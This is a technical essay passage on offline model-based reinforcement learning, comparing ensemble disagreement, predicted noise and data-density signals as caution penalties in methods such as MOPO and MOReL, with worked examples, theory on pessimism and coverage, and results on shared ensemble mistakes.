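The two practical penalties did about equally well on the first two tasks, and predicted noise did better on the two that required new behavior. On the running task, neither did better than using no penalty. Returns are a poor test of a caution signal, because predicted noise scored higher than the true error on the jumping task even though it cannot be a more accurate measure of that error.

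Predicted noise may work as well as it does because these simulators are deterministic. Benechehab and colleagues point out that all of the model's error is then epistemic. σ therefore reflects how badly the network fits, which a planner should know. Behind an unpredictable taxi, by contrast, σ would mostly reflect the taxi's unpredictability. The same reasoning suggests that adding predicted noise to disagreement does little damage in such simulators. Lu and colleagues ran an automated search over six penalties and other settings on 12 D4RL datasets. The search selected the total ensemble variance or its square root on nine datasets, the largest predicted noise on three, and the pairwise difference on none.

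### Ending a rollout or charging for it

MOReL's HALT state turns disagreement into a yes-or-no decision, which requires a threshold. Kidambi and colleagues compute the largest difference between any two models' predictions for every recorded state-action pair, then set the threshold at the average of these differences plus β standard deviations. If the average is 0.5 meters, the standard deviation is 0.4 meters and β is 5, the threshold is 2.5 meters. An imagined rollout continues behind the taxi, where the difference is 0.2 meters, and ends behind the snowplow, where it is 4.0 meters. The final reward is the lowest reward in the recordings minus 30 to 200 points.

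With the largest β that Kidambi and colleagues allow, the threshold equals the highest disagreement in the recordings, so every recorded pair counts as known. With β at zero, the threshold is the average disagreement, so recorded pairs above the average count as unknown. The choice of β therefore matters a good deal, but they set such parameters by running policies in the real environment, which is not possible in the offline setting.

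In their theory, the return a policy can lose through halting is proportional to the expected value of γ^T, where T is the step at which the policy first reaches an unknown pair. With γ = 0.99, a good policy that gets there after 300 steps can lose only about 5% as much as one that gets there immediately. Their limit on how far the adjusted estimate can exceed the true return is loose. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the model misplaces up to 1% of the next state's probability in known regions, the limit still allows the estimate to be up to 198 points too high, although true returns in that setting only range from −100 to 100. A useful guarantee would need a much more accurate model, and low disagreement among four networks does not establish that accuracy.

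MOPO's soft penalty lets the rollout continue. With λ = 1, it would subtract 2.1 points for each step behind the taxi and 0.6 for each step behind the snowplow. Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the ideal case in which u never understates the model's error and the planner finds the best policy under the penalized reward. That policy's true return is then at least as high as any other policy's true return minus twice the penalty the other policy accumulates in the model. Suppose one policy has a true return of 100 and accumulates a penalty of 5, while another has a true return of 130 and accumulates 30. Subtracting twice the penalty gives 90 for the first and 70 for the second, so the planner's choice must have a true return of at least 90.

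A designer can combine either formula with either mechanism. Lu and colleagues, for instance, use MOReL's pairwise difference as a soft penalty.

### What disagreement depends on besides data

Regularization can remove disagreement where a planner needs it. A common form, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly toward zero during training. In the braking model, the recordings keep a close to 8 but don't constrain b, so weight decay shrinks b to zero in every member. All three members then predict the same loss on ice, 8 m/s, with no disagreement. If the true loss is 1.5 m/s, each of them is wrong by 6.5 m/s.

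The architecture also limits how far the members' predictions can differ. If every member is a straight line fitted to thousands of examples, their predictions will be close even far outside the recorded range, whether or not the true relationship bends there. More flexible networks can diverge sooner, while members that share layers are less able to diverge. In MOReL, each network predicts the change in the state and adds it to the current state. This is sensible for short time steps, but if every network's output is near zero, all the members will predict a next state close to the current one, and their disagreement will be low.

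Ensemble size changes the scale of the signal. If the members' predictions of a single number follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest is 2.06 standard deviations with four members, 2.70 with seven and 3.26 with twelve. A threshold chosen for four members would therefore flag many more state-action pairs with twelve, even though neither the data nor the typical difference between two members has changed. The expected variance of the members' mean predictions grows by only about 22% from four members to twelve if it is computed by dividing by N, and doesn't grow at all if it is computed by dividing by N − 1.

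Lu and colleagues observed the same pattern in trained ensembles. As the researchers added members, penalties that take a maximum shifted most and the total ensemble variance shifted least. The best size varied by dataset, with their search choosing from 6 to 13 members, while the usual number is seven. A method can also use different members for the penalty and the rollout. MOPO computes its penalty from all seven networks but generates transitions with only the five that predict held-out data best.

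### Forcing members to differ

One way to keep training from erasing the differences between members is to leave part of each member untrained. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed this in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Each member is the sum of two networks. One is trainable, and the other, called the prior function, keeps its random initial weights permanently. Training adjusts the first network until the sum fits the data.

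Suppose the three prior functions in the braking model contribute 1, −2 and 0.5 for braking and −4, 1 and 3 for ice. The trainable parts learn to contribute 7, 10 and 7.5 for braking, so each member predicts a loss of 8 m/s on a dry road. Weight decay still shrinks the trainable contribution for ice to zero, but it cannot change the prior functions. The members therefore disagree again on ice, predicting losses of 4, 9 and 11 m/s.

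Osband and colleagues developed the method mainly to help agents explore, which means seeking out uncertain actions rather than avoiding them. They prove that, for linear models with normally distributed noise, the method gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior (the distribution over models given the data) if random noise is also added to the training targets. The proof does not extend to neural networks.

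The designer also has to choose how large the prior functions should be. If they were ten times smaller, the predictions on ice would be 7.6, 8.1 and 8.3 m/s. The disagreement would be a tenth as large, even though the recordings contain just as little information about ice. Randomized priors therefore make members more likely to disagree away from the data, but the size of the disagreement is not an estimate of the model's error.

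### One calibrated model instead of an ensemble

Benechehab and colleagues question whether an ensemble is necessary. They train a single "density net" and use its predicted noise as the penalty, which amounts to MOPO's formula with one member. The name can mislead, because the density is p(s′|s,a), the probability of the next state given the current state and action. It does not measure how common the state and action are in the recordings, so it is not a familiarity signal. It is not a disagreement signal either, because there is only one model.

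The network is autoregressive, meaning it predicts the numbers in the next state one at a time and uses each prediction as an input for the next. This helps when the numbers depend on one another. For example, if a state records an angle as a sine and a cosine, their squares must add to 1. A network that predicts both independently can produce impossible pairs, while an autoregressive one can use the sine to narrow down the cosine.

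The experiments cover one simulated robot, the one-legged hopper, with three training runs per result. Benechehab and colleagues let the ensemble use whichever of three penalties worked best (the largest predicted noise, the largest pairwise difference or the total ensemble standard deviation), so it was not limited to a poor formula. The table shows the normalized D4RL scores.

| Source of the recordings | One autoregressive network | One ordinary network | Ensemble |
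|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 31.3 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Partly trained policy | 67.0 | 33.1 | 14.1 |
| Everything recorded while training that policy | 70.6 | 33.2 | 29.0 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | 64.2 | not tested | 32.1 |

The autoregressive network scored much higher than the ensemble on three datasets and about the same on the fourth. The ordinary network had no such advantage, so most of the improvement seems to come from the autoregressive design rather than from using one network instead of several. The scores are quite uncertain, with 90% intervals of about 20 points either way for the autoregressive network on the last two datasets.

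Benechehab and colleagues attribute the result to calibration, meaning that the predicted noise matches the size of the actual errors. They measure it on recordings held out from training, with a statistic that is 0 for perfect calibration. For the partly trained policy, the statistic was 0.056 for the autoregressive network and 0.233 for the ensemble, whose predicted spread was too wide. They explain this using the formula for total variance. If each member's σ already matches its error, adding the variance of the members' means overstates the error. The autoregressive network did worse over longer rollouts. On the random-policy data, its ten-step predictions explained about 50% of the variation in the true states, compared with 94% for the ensemble.

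These results do not show that disagreement is the weaker signal. MOReL, which relies on disagreement, has higher published scores on all four datasets (53.6, 95.4, 93.6 and 108.7), although that comparison is also confounded because MOReL adds a velocity measurement to the hopper's state and the evaluation procedures differ. The calibration test uses held-out data from the same recordings, but a planner most needs the signal outside the situations they cover. There, training constrains σ no more than it constrains μ, and a single network provides no second prediction to compare.

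## How the amount of data relates to model error

A familiarity signal can replace a disagreement signal only if more nearby data reliably means a smaller error. For a few simple models, one can calculate exactly how data, disagreement and error are related, and when the two signals coincide.

### Separate states

Suppose the dynamics model is a table with one entry per state-action pair, and each entry is the average of the outcomes recorded there. If single outcomes vary around their true mean with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent outcomes typically misses that mean by

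σ / √n

The standard error of an action's estimated reward is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward and n is the number of visits, so four times as many visits halve it. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) uses an introductory example in which σ is 1 for every action, so the variance of each estimated reward is 1/n. The standard error then depends only on the visit count, and the least-visited action has the least reliable estimate.

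Disagreement gives nearly the same ranking in this case. If each ensemble member averages its own bootstrap sample of the n outcomes, the members' averages also spread out by about σ/√n. The rankings diverge when n is very small. After a single visit, every member whose sample includes the outcome estimates the same value, so those members agree exactly about a pair with almost no data.

When the noise level σ differs between states, the number of visits alone doesn't determine the error. A state with 10 visits and a noise level of 0.01 can have a smaller error than one with 10,000 visits and a noise level of 1.

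| Visits | Noise σ | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | about 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |

The model's error in the rarer state is a third of its error in the noisy state, with a thousandth of the data. The noisy state would need 100,000 visits to reach the same error. Visit counts therefore rank the two states in the wrong order. A bootstrap ensemble would usually rank them correctly, because when ten outcomes are close together, the averages of their resamples are too. Both standard errors apply to the mean outcome, though, and a single outcome in the noisy state will still miss the prediction by about 1, however many visits are recorded.

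Theorists often use counts anyway, because a count can give a safe upper limit on the error. In one basic algorithm, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) subtracts the following penalty from the estimated value of each pair:

C · H · log(HSA/δ) / √n

Here C is a constant, H is the number of steps in an episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. The formula has no term for noise. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the total reward of an episode cannot vary by more than H, so a large enough penalty can cover even the noisiest pair. However, this can put the most caution in the wrong place. In the example above, the rarer state has a smaller error than the common one, but its penalty is about 32 times as large. A pair with no visits gets the same penalty as a pair with one.

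### Fitting a line

In a table, recordings of one state carry no information about any other. Most dynamics models share parameters between states, so a recording in one place also affects predictions elsewhere. The simplest such model is linear regression, which predicts φ(x)ᵀw. The input x is the state and action, φ(x) is a list of features that the designer computes from it, and w is a list of weights to learn. In the Bayesian version, the designer starts with a normal distribution over the possible weights, called the prior, and updates it with the recordings. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes, derives the variance of the predicted mean at a new input x\*:

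φ(x\*)ᵀ A⁻¹ φ(x\*), where A = (1/σ²) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ + Σ_p⁻¹

The sum runs over the recorded inputs xᵢ, and Σ_p is the covariance of the prior. Recordings that vary a lot in some feature make A large in that direction, which makes the variance small there. The recorded outcomes do not appear in the formula. If σ is known, they affect the prediction but not its variance, so a designer could calculate the variance from the inputs alone, before observing any outcomes.

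The variance is therefore a familiarity signal, measured in the model's own features. It is also an ideal disagreement signal, because it is the spread of predictions across all possible weights, counted according to their probability given the data. The randomized-prior ensembles of Osband and colleagues sample from exactly this distribution in the linear case, so with enough members their variance of the means approaches the formula. With a separate feature for every state-action pair and a weak prior, the formula reduces to σ²/n, as in the table. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen, in *Lecture 3 and 4*, add σ², the aleatoric part, to this variance to get the variance of a single new outcome.

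Familiarity in features can differ greatly from density, as a line through the origin shows. It has one feature, x itself, and one weight, its slope. Suppose the recordings contain 100 points spread evenly from −1 to 1. Their squares add up to about 33.3, so with a weak prior the standard error at x\* is

σ · |x\*| / √33.3

At 1, the edge of the data, the standard error is about 0.17σ. At 3 it is about 0.52σ, although the density of the recordings there is zero. A table entry would need almost four visits to reach the same accuracy. At 0 the standard error is zero, because every line through the origin predicts 0 there, and it would stay zero if the designer deleted all the recordings near 0. This model's standard error at x\* depends on how far x\* is from the origin, not on how far it is from the nearest recording.

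### When the true function bends

The standard error of 0.52σ is correct only if the true relationship is a line. Suppose it is sin(x) instead, and σ = 0.1. Between −1 and 1, the best-fitting line is never more than about 0.06 away from the sine curve. That is less than the noise, so the curvature would be hard to see in a plot of the recordings. At 3, the line predicts 2.7, but the true value is 0.14. The error is about 2.6, roughly fifty times the calculated standard error of 0.05.

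An ensemble of such lines would agree on roughly 2.7. More data from the same range would make the predictions look more certain without making them more accurate. With 10,000 recordings, the standard error at 3 would fall to 0.005, but the prediction error would still be about 2.6.

The same 100 recordings give very different results with other features. The table below shows the error that remains once the noise in the recordings averages out, assuming a prior standard deviation of 1 for every weight.

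| Features | Standard error at 3 | Actual error at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| x and x³ | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Bell-shaped bumps of width 0.5, centered on −1, 0 and 1 | below 0.001 | 0.14 |

Adding x³ allows many curves that fit the recordings almost equally well but diverge outside them, so the standard error at 3 is large enough to cover the actual error. With the three bumps, the formula gives almost no uncertainty at 3, because the bumps have faded almost to zero there and the model predicts roughly 0 whatever its weights are. The actual error is small only because the sine wave happens to be close to 0 there. At 4.7, where the sine wave is −1, the error would be 1 and the calculated uncertainty even lower.

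A density computed from the inputs alone does not depend on the dynamics model, so it would be zero at 3 in all three rows. It therefore cannot show that one model generalizes better than another, but it detects the gap in the data even when the dynamics model's features are poorly chosen.

The calculation also requires features that the designer fixes in advance. A neural network learns its features during training, so the recorded outcomes affect which inputs it represents as similar. Disagreement between networks may then depend on the outcomes as well as on where the inputs lie, and there is no longer a general reason for model disagreement and data density to coincide.

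### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process replaces the list of features with a kernel k(x,x′), which states how strongly the designer expects the function's values at two inputs to vary together. A common choice is

k(x,x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / (2ℓ²))

where the length-scale ℓ is roughly how far one has to move before the function changes much. The variance of the predicted mean is

k(x\*,x\*) − k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k\*

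where k\* lists the kernel values between the query and each recorded input, K holds the kernel values between the recorded inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the variance before any data, and the second is the reduction due to the recordings. Once again the outcomes do not appear, as long as the designer does not use them to choose ℓ or σ.

With a single noise-free recording and a length-scale ℓ of 1, the standard deviation is 0.47 at a distance of 0.5, 0.80 at a distance of 1, and 0.99 at a distance of 2. It behaves much like the distance to the nearest data, except that it levels off at 1, whereas the line's standard error keeps growing. It also depends heavily on ℓ. At a distance of 3, the standard deviation is almost exactly 1 if ℓ is 1, but only 0.29 if ℓ is 10. A designer who overestimates how smooth the environment is will get low uncertainty far from the data,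 for the same reason as with the line. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (Suh, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes a limit on how quickly the model's error can change, and uses that limit to bound the error by the distance to the data.

The variance of a Gaussian process's prediction depends mainly on data near the query. *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves* (2019) derives an upper limit on this variance from the number of recordings within some radius of the query. A larger radius includes more recordings, but the added ones are less informative, so choosing the radius is similar to choosing the width in a kernel density estimate. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) shows that dense sampling along a single line through the query is enough to bring the variance there to zero,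 so the recordings do not have to surround the query. A driving log in which only the speed varies could therefore support accurate predictions at every speed within its range, even though it covers very little of the state space.

*Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (2023) relies on the fact that a Gaussian process's variance never rises when the number of recordings grows. The density at an input can fall when data is added elsewhere, because density must add up to 1 over all inputs. If the designer doubles the driving log from the earlier example by adding only highway recordings, the joint density of braking for a mattress drops from 0.00009 to 0.000045. A fixed density threshold might now reject a pair that it accepted before, even though the model still has the same nine examples of what happens next. Raw counts avoid this problem because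 the count for that pair stays at nine.

### What pessimism theory requires

In theoretical work, pessimism means planning with a penalty on uncertain state-action pairs. Many earlier guarantees for offline learning required the data to cover everything any policy might do, which real datasets rarely achieve. Guarantees for pessimistic planning require much less coverage.

Jin and colleagues prove a guarantee similar to MOPO's. Their penalty Γ(s,a) must, with high probability, be at least as large as the error in the estimated value of every pair. If the planner subtracts this penalty at each step, its policy falls short of the best policy by no more than

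2 · (the expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path in the real environment)

States that only worse policies visit are not included in the sum. A valid penalty removes the loss from chance overestimates and leaves only the loss from uncertainty along the good path. The learned policy can also outperform the one that produced the data if the data cover the better path well enough.

For linear models the penalty is

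Γ(s,a) = β · √(φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a)), where Λ = Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ + I

and φᵢ is the feature list of the i-th recorded pair. Apart from the factor β, this is the standard deviation from Bayesian regression with σ = 1, as Jin and colleagues point out. In this setting, familiarity in features, disagreement among plausible models and a valid limit on the error are all the same quantity up to a constant.

In the tabular case, Γ becomes β/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times a step appears in the recordings. Suppose the best policy always follows the same 20 steps, and each appears 99 times. Γ then sums to 20β/10 = 2β over the 20 steps, and the loss is at most twice that, 4β. With 399 recordings of each step, the loss is at most 2β. If one step is missing and the others appear 99 times each, the limit is 5.8β, and more data about states outside these 20 steps will not lower it.

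These limits are useful mainly for showing what affects the loss, because β is large and grows in proportion to both the number of features and the number of steps. With 20 of each, and with an unspecified constant in the formula set to 1, β exceeds 400, while a policy can lose at most 20 points in 20 steps. However, Jin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm loses at least a constant times the same sum without β, so a better penalty cannot remove the need for data about the good path.

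Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, extend the idea beyond linear models. The usual measure of coverage is a density ratio, the largest value of

d(s,a) / ρ(s,a)

where d is how often the good policy visits a pair and ρ is how common the pair is in the recordings. If the policy ever visits a pair that the recordings lack, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee is empty. Uehara and Sun compare errors instead. For every candidate model, they divide its average squared error on the pairs the policy visits by its average squared error on the recorded pairs, and they take the largest result as the coverage coefficient. If the coefficient is 5, a candidate with an average squared error of 0.01 on the recordings has at most 0.05 along the policy's path. Any model that is badly wrong where the policy goes must then also be wrong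 on the recordings, where the designer can detect it. The coefficient is never larger than the density ratio.

For linear models, one can calculate such a coefficient from the features alone. Suppose a good policy always operates at x = 3, and the recordings cover −1 to 1. For lines through the origin, a wrong slope causes squared errors proportional to x². Since x² is 9 at x = 3 and averages 1/3 over the recordings, the coefficient is 27. Dividing 27 by the 100 recordings and taking the square root gives the 0.52 from before. With the features x and x³, the coefficient is about 28,000, and with a separate table entry for every input, it is infinite. The guaranteed loss grows with the square root of the coefficient divided by the number of recordings. If the rest of the bound stays the same, the cubic model needs about a thousand times as much data as the line for the same guarantee.

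Structure in the environment can reduce the requirement too. Suppose a state consists of ten on-off switches, and each switch's next setting depends only on its current setting and the action. The switches have 1,024 possible combinations, and a good policy may well reach one that the recordings lack. If each setting of each switch occurs with each action in at least 5% of the recordings, the density ratio for any single switch is still at most 20. Uehara and Sun prove a guarantee that depends on these separate ratios rather than on the ratio for whole states.

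Their algorithm uses disagreement between models in a worst-case way. It keeps every candidate model that fits the recordings about as well as the best one, and chooses the policy whose lowest predicted return among those models is highest. It needs no density estimate, but the search is computationally impractical, so they also propose drawing a new model from the Bayesian posterior for each small policy update. Because the model keeps changing, the policy cannot easily keep exploiting the same error. This version has a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over the prior and not for every environment.

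All of this assumes that the model class contains the true model, which is false in the sine example. The coefficient for lines is still 27, but it measures only how lines differ from one another, and no line that fits the recordings is also right at 3. Measuring coverage in features requires less of the recordings only because it assumes more about the model class, and those assumptions can be tested only where there are data.

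### Common, rare, well predicted, badly predicted

A model can predict a common input badly or a rare one well. In the table below, the familiarity signal is based on counts or input density, and the disagreement signal is based on the spread of the models' mean predictions. The new example is a V-shaped relationship with its point at 0. The best-fitting line through the origin is flat and has an error of 1 at the edge of the data, no matter how many recordings there are.

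| | Well predicted | Badly predicted |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Many visits, little noise and a model that can fit them. Neither signal flags it. | A line fitted to many recordings of a V shape, or single outcomes in the state with 10,000 visits and noise 1. Neither signal flags it. |
| **Rare** | The state with 10 visits and noise 0.01, or a line queried at 3 when the truth is a line. Familiarity flags it needlessly, and disagreement is low. | A query at 3 when the truth is a sine wave. Familiarity flags it. Disagreement flags it with the features x and x³ but not with x alone. |

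## Rare states: correct generalization and shared mistakes

When an ensemble agrees about a state that the recordings barely cover, its models may have learned a rule that still holds there, or they may all be making the same mistake. A limit on data density needlessly rules out useful behavior if the rule holds. If the models share a mistake, a disagreement signal stays low and the planner can act on a wrong prediction.

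### Rules that carry over to new states

Suppose a robot moves along a straight corridor, and each push takes it 1 meter forward. The recordings cover only the first 8 meters. Every model in the ensemble learns that the new position is the old position plus 1. The density of the recordings is zero at 12 meters, and a planner with a density limit would never go there, even though all the predictions are correct if the corridor continues.

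In 2020, Yu and colleagues designed the jumping and angled-running tasks mentioned earlier to test this kind of generalization. For jumping, they increased the two-legged robot's reward by 15 times its body's height above the starting position. For angled running, they rewarded the four-legged robot for running at 30 degrees to the recorded direction.

"MOPO: Model-based Offline Policy Optimization" compares MOPO with several other methods. BEAR and the two versions of BRAC have no dynamics model. BEAR keeps the policy to actions that the behavior policy might have taken, and BRAC penalizes departures from that policy. SAC has neither a model nor a restriction, and MBPO has a model but no penalty. The table shows average returns.

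| | Jumping | Running at 30° |
|---|---|---|
| Average recorded episode | −1,023 | 867 |
| Best recorded episode | 1,809 | 2,312 |
| SAC | −3,588 | −966 |
| BEAR | 17 | 1,658 |
| BRAC-p | 1,070 | 1,807 |
| BRAC-v | 871 | 2,333 |
| MBPO | 2,971 | 14 |
| MOPO | 4,017 | 2,531 |

On the jumping task, MOPO earned more than twice the reward of the best recorded episode, while none of the restricted methods matched that episode. The running task is weaker evidence, because MOPO beat the best recorded episode by only 9% and BRAC-v roughly equaled it. The rewarded direction there is 30 degrees from straight ahead, so a robot that runs straight already moves in that direction at 87% of its speed (the cosine of 30 degrees) and doesn't have to change much.

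The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of staying close to the data, because the restricted methods have no dynamics model either. MBPO's score on the jumping task suggests that the model accounts for much of the gain there. A cleaner test would keep the same model and planner and replace MOPO's penalty with a density limit.

Physics may explain the successes. A body in the air accelerates downward at the same rate whatever its height, and a level floor is the same in every direction. But a rule can hold in the environment without the networks having learned it. When Yu and colleagues increased the angle, MOPO scored 2,571 at 45 degrees, below the best recorded episode's 3,169. At 60 degrees it scored 841, about the same as the average recorded episode, and at 90 degrees it scored −503, although the floor is just as uniform in that direction as at 30 degrees. Yu and colleagues conclude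 that MOPO fails when a task requires states completely outside the data.

*Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) reports a similar limit on a harder version of the jumping task. One method it compared scored 4,412 on the original task but −1,882 on the harder one. The best method scored 5,218 on the original and 4,868 on the harder one, so the harder task could be learned from the recordings.

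### Between the data and beyond them

One compromise is to trust a network between recorded examples but not far beyond them. A new point is an interpolation if it is a weighted average of recorded points, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data, and predicting outside it is extrapolation. With recordings at 2 and 8 meters, predicting at 5 meters is interpolation and predicting at 12 meters is extrapolation.

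Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, studied this distinction for Q-values, not for dynamics models. They trained networks on a simple task in which an agent moves along a line toward a goal, using recordings that covered different parts of the line. The errors tended to be low inside the convex hull and near its edges. For very wide networks under idealized assumptions, they also prove that the output at a new point differs from the output at the nearest recorded point by at most

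C · (√(m·d) + 2d)

Here d is the distance between the two points, m is the smaller of their distances from the origin, and C is a constant. If C and m are both 1, the limit is 0.12 when d is 0.01 and 3 when d is 1. d has a fixed maximum inside the hull but can grow indefinitely outside it.

The method they built on this result, DOGE, learns a distance g(s,a). For each recorded state and action, it draws random actions and trains a network to predict how far each one is from the recorded action, so the network learns the average distance from an action to all the actions recorded in that state. The policy may choose any actions as long as its average g does not exceed the average g of the recorded actions.

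Suppose half the recorded actions in some state steer by −0.5 and half by +0.5. The average distance from either one to the recorded actions is 0.5. The average distance from steering straight ahead, at 0, is also 0.5, although nobody recorded that action. For +1, it is 1.0. A behavior prior that closely fits the recordings would reject both 0 and +1, while DOGE treats 0 as no worse than a recorded action.

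To show what stricter methods can lose, Li and colleagues removed the transitions in two small areas from recordings of a robot walking through a maze. Both areas lay on the route to the goal and had plenty of data nearby. Three leading offline methods then performed very badly, even though a policy that generalized across the short gaps could have reached the goal.

However, the theorem limits only how much the network's output changes between nearby points. The true outcome can change abruptly over the same distance. For example, if some recorded drivers steered by −0.5 and others by +0.5 to pass a post on either side, steering straight ahead interpolates between their actions but hits the post.

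### An unseen wall

Now suppose the corridor has a wall at 10 meters. The recordings still end at 8 meters, so every model was trained only on free motion. At 10 meters, each model predicts that a push will move the robot 1 meter, but the true displacement is 0.

| Position | Distance to nearest recording | Predicted displacement, all models | Disagreement | Error if the corridor is open | Error if there is a wall |
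|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0 m | 1 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 m | 2 m | 1 m | 0 | 0 | 1 m |

If the goal is at 14 meters, the planner calculates that four more pushes from the wall will reach it. A larger penalty weight λ makes no difference, because it multiplies a disagreement of zero. Planning again after every push doesn't help either, because the robot is still at 10 meters and the models still predict a displacement of 1, so the planner pushes again.

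The recordings are identical whether or not the wall exists. Any signal computed only from the recordings and the proposed action therefore has the same value in both cases. A distance limit of 1 meter stops the robot in both, though stopping is only necessary if the wall exists. The disagreement signal allows the push in both. A better density estimate or a larger ensemble cannot remove this ambiguity.

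### Why models share a mistake

The simplest cause of shared mistakes is shared data. As with the dry-road recordings, resampling cannot add situations that the data lacks. Adding ensemble members does not help either, because a hundred models trained on the same open corridor can all learn the same rule.

A shared architecture can also make models agree on a wrong prediction, as happened with the straight lines fitted to a sine curve. If every network in an ensemble is biased toward smooth changes, none is likely to predict a sudden stop that never appeared in the recordings. Lu and colleagues found that even successful penalties can assign high certainty to inputs far from the recordings.

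Randomized prior functions, described earlier, could make the models disagree at 10 meters. But the models would then disagree whether or not there was a wall, because the recordings constrain the predictions equally little in both cases. The planner would therefore avoid the open corridor too, much as it would under a density limit.

Models can also make the same mistakes because they share parts of a network. Designers sometimes train one large network, called the trunk, with several small output networks attached, because this takes less computation than training several complete models. If the trunk maps two different situations to the same internal features, every output network receives the same input for both, so each one makes the same prediction for both.

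Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured the effect of a shared trunk in the Robotic World Model, a simulator learned from recordings of a walking four-legged robot. RWM-U, a follow-up to that model, uses disagreement among five ensemble members as a reward penalty. Any two members share 89% of their parameters. Singh trained five complete models from different random starts and compared them with retrained ensembles that used the original shared design. The test data were four separate stretches of 400 time steps from two episodes held out from training.

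The table gives the average error divided by the spread of the predictions, which would be 0.80 for a calibrated bell curve. It also gives coverage, the share of errors no larger than the spread, which should be 68.27%.

| | Shared trunk | Independently trained |
|---|---|---|
| Error divided by spread, one step | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Error divided by spread, 100 steps | 10.5 | 5.2 |
| Coverage, one step | 35.93% | 50.00% |
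| Coverage, 100 steps | 8.19% | 15.31% |
| Coverage, 100 steps, each member continuing from its own predictions | 46% | 60% |

At 100 steps, independent training reduced the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 2.03, but the average error was still 5.2 times the spread. Part of the gain came from better predictions, as the independent models' spread was 1.65 times as large and their error was smaller by a factor of 1.23. When Singh repeated the comparison on 20 stretches covering all ten episodes, the ratio fell by a factor of 1.8. The independent models also had 3.5 times as many parameters, and with equal capacity the gain was too small to confirm from four stretches. A shared trunk therefore probably explains some of the excess agreement, but far from all of it.

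The 15.31% figure also exaggerates how much the independent models agree. After every step, RWM-U's evaluation averages the members' predictions and gives them all that average as the next input. This erases their differences while the error keeps accumulating. When each member continued from its own predictions, coverage rose to 60% on the four stretches. It reached only 48% in the larger test, which used three independent members instead of five. Even in the one-step result, which this averaging doesn't affect, the independent models covered only half of the errors.

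Disagreement was still useful for ranking. On the published version of RWM-U, its rank correlation with the error over 100 steps was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ordering. A larger λ can correct a spread that is always too small by the same factor, but on this model the necessary factor grew from 6.6 at one step to 42 over 368 steps.

These measurements come from one robot with one gait on flat ground, and the test episodes differ from the training episodes only in the commanded speed. They include nothing comparable to an unseen wall. Singh also did not train a policy, so the study does not measure how much the excess agreement reduces reward or safety. But it shows that independently trained models can be overconfident in the same predictions even on fairly ordinary data.

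### Needless refusal or unnoticed danger

Whether a designer should accept the refusals of a density limit or the missed dangers of a disagreement signal depends on the stakes. Suppose a route through unrecorded territory gains 30 points over the familiar route if the models are right. If they share a mistake, it loses 1,000 points because the robot is damaged. With p as the probability of a shared mistake, the new route is worthwhile on average only if

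30 · (1 − p) > 1,000 · p

This requires p to be below 2.9%. If a mistake loses only 70 points, as it might in a simulator where the episode restarts, the route is worthwhile as long as p is below 30%. Benchmarks like the jumping task are closer to the second case, so success there is weak support for relying on model agreement when the hardware is expensive.

The two errors also differ in how easily a designer can find them. A density limit leaves a record of rejected plans, which the designer can examine and perhaps use to collect more data. A shared mistake produces a plan that looks as safe as any other until the robot carries it out.

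But refusing a rare action can be unsafe. In the driving log from earlier, a strict behavior prior rejects hard braking on an open highway because drivers rarely did it there. If a car ahead stops suddenly, hard braking may be the right response, and the models may predict its effect well because their training data includes hard braking elsewhere. Rejecting it could then cause a collision.

### Checking before acting

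A designer can test whether the ensemble's agreement is trustworthy by removing a whole region from the recordings, retraining the ensemble and comparing its predictions with the removed data. Removing random transitions is too easy a test, because their neighbors stay in the training set. The region should resemble the gap that the planner would have to cross. In the corridor, removing the data from 3 to 5 meters tests interpolation, while removing the last 2 meters of data tests extrapolation over the same distance as the gap between the last recording and the wall.

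If the models agree in the removed region and are right, they have learned a rule that extends at least to that region. If they agree and are wrong, the designer has found a shared mistake without risking the robot. Showing that shared mistakes are rare takes many such tests. Finding none in eight independent regions rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 31%. Ruling out rates above the 2.9% in the example above would take about 100 regions. Even that calculation assumes that the removed regions resemble the ones the planner will enter, which is false if the planner reaches a wall and no recording contains one.

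The designer can use known physical symmetries to test the models where there are no recordings. If the floor is level and open, the designer can rotate every recorded transition of the four-legged robot by 60 degrees. The rotated transitions are correct examples of movements the robot never made, so the designer can check the models against them or add them to the training data.

*Look Beneath the Surface* (2023) uses time-reversal symmetry instead. For many mechanical systems, a film of the motion played backward also shows a possible motion. The paper builds this symmetry into a dynamics model for small datasets and treats out-of-distribution samples as more reliable the better they comply with it. A clear violation is a reason to distrust a sample even when all ensemble members agree.

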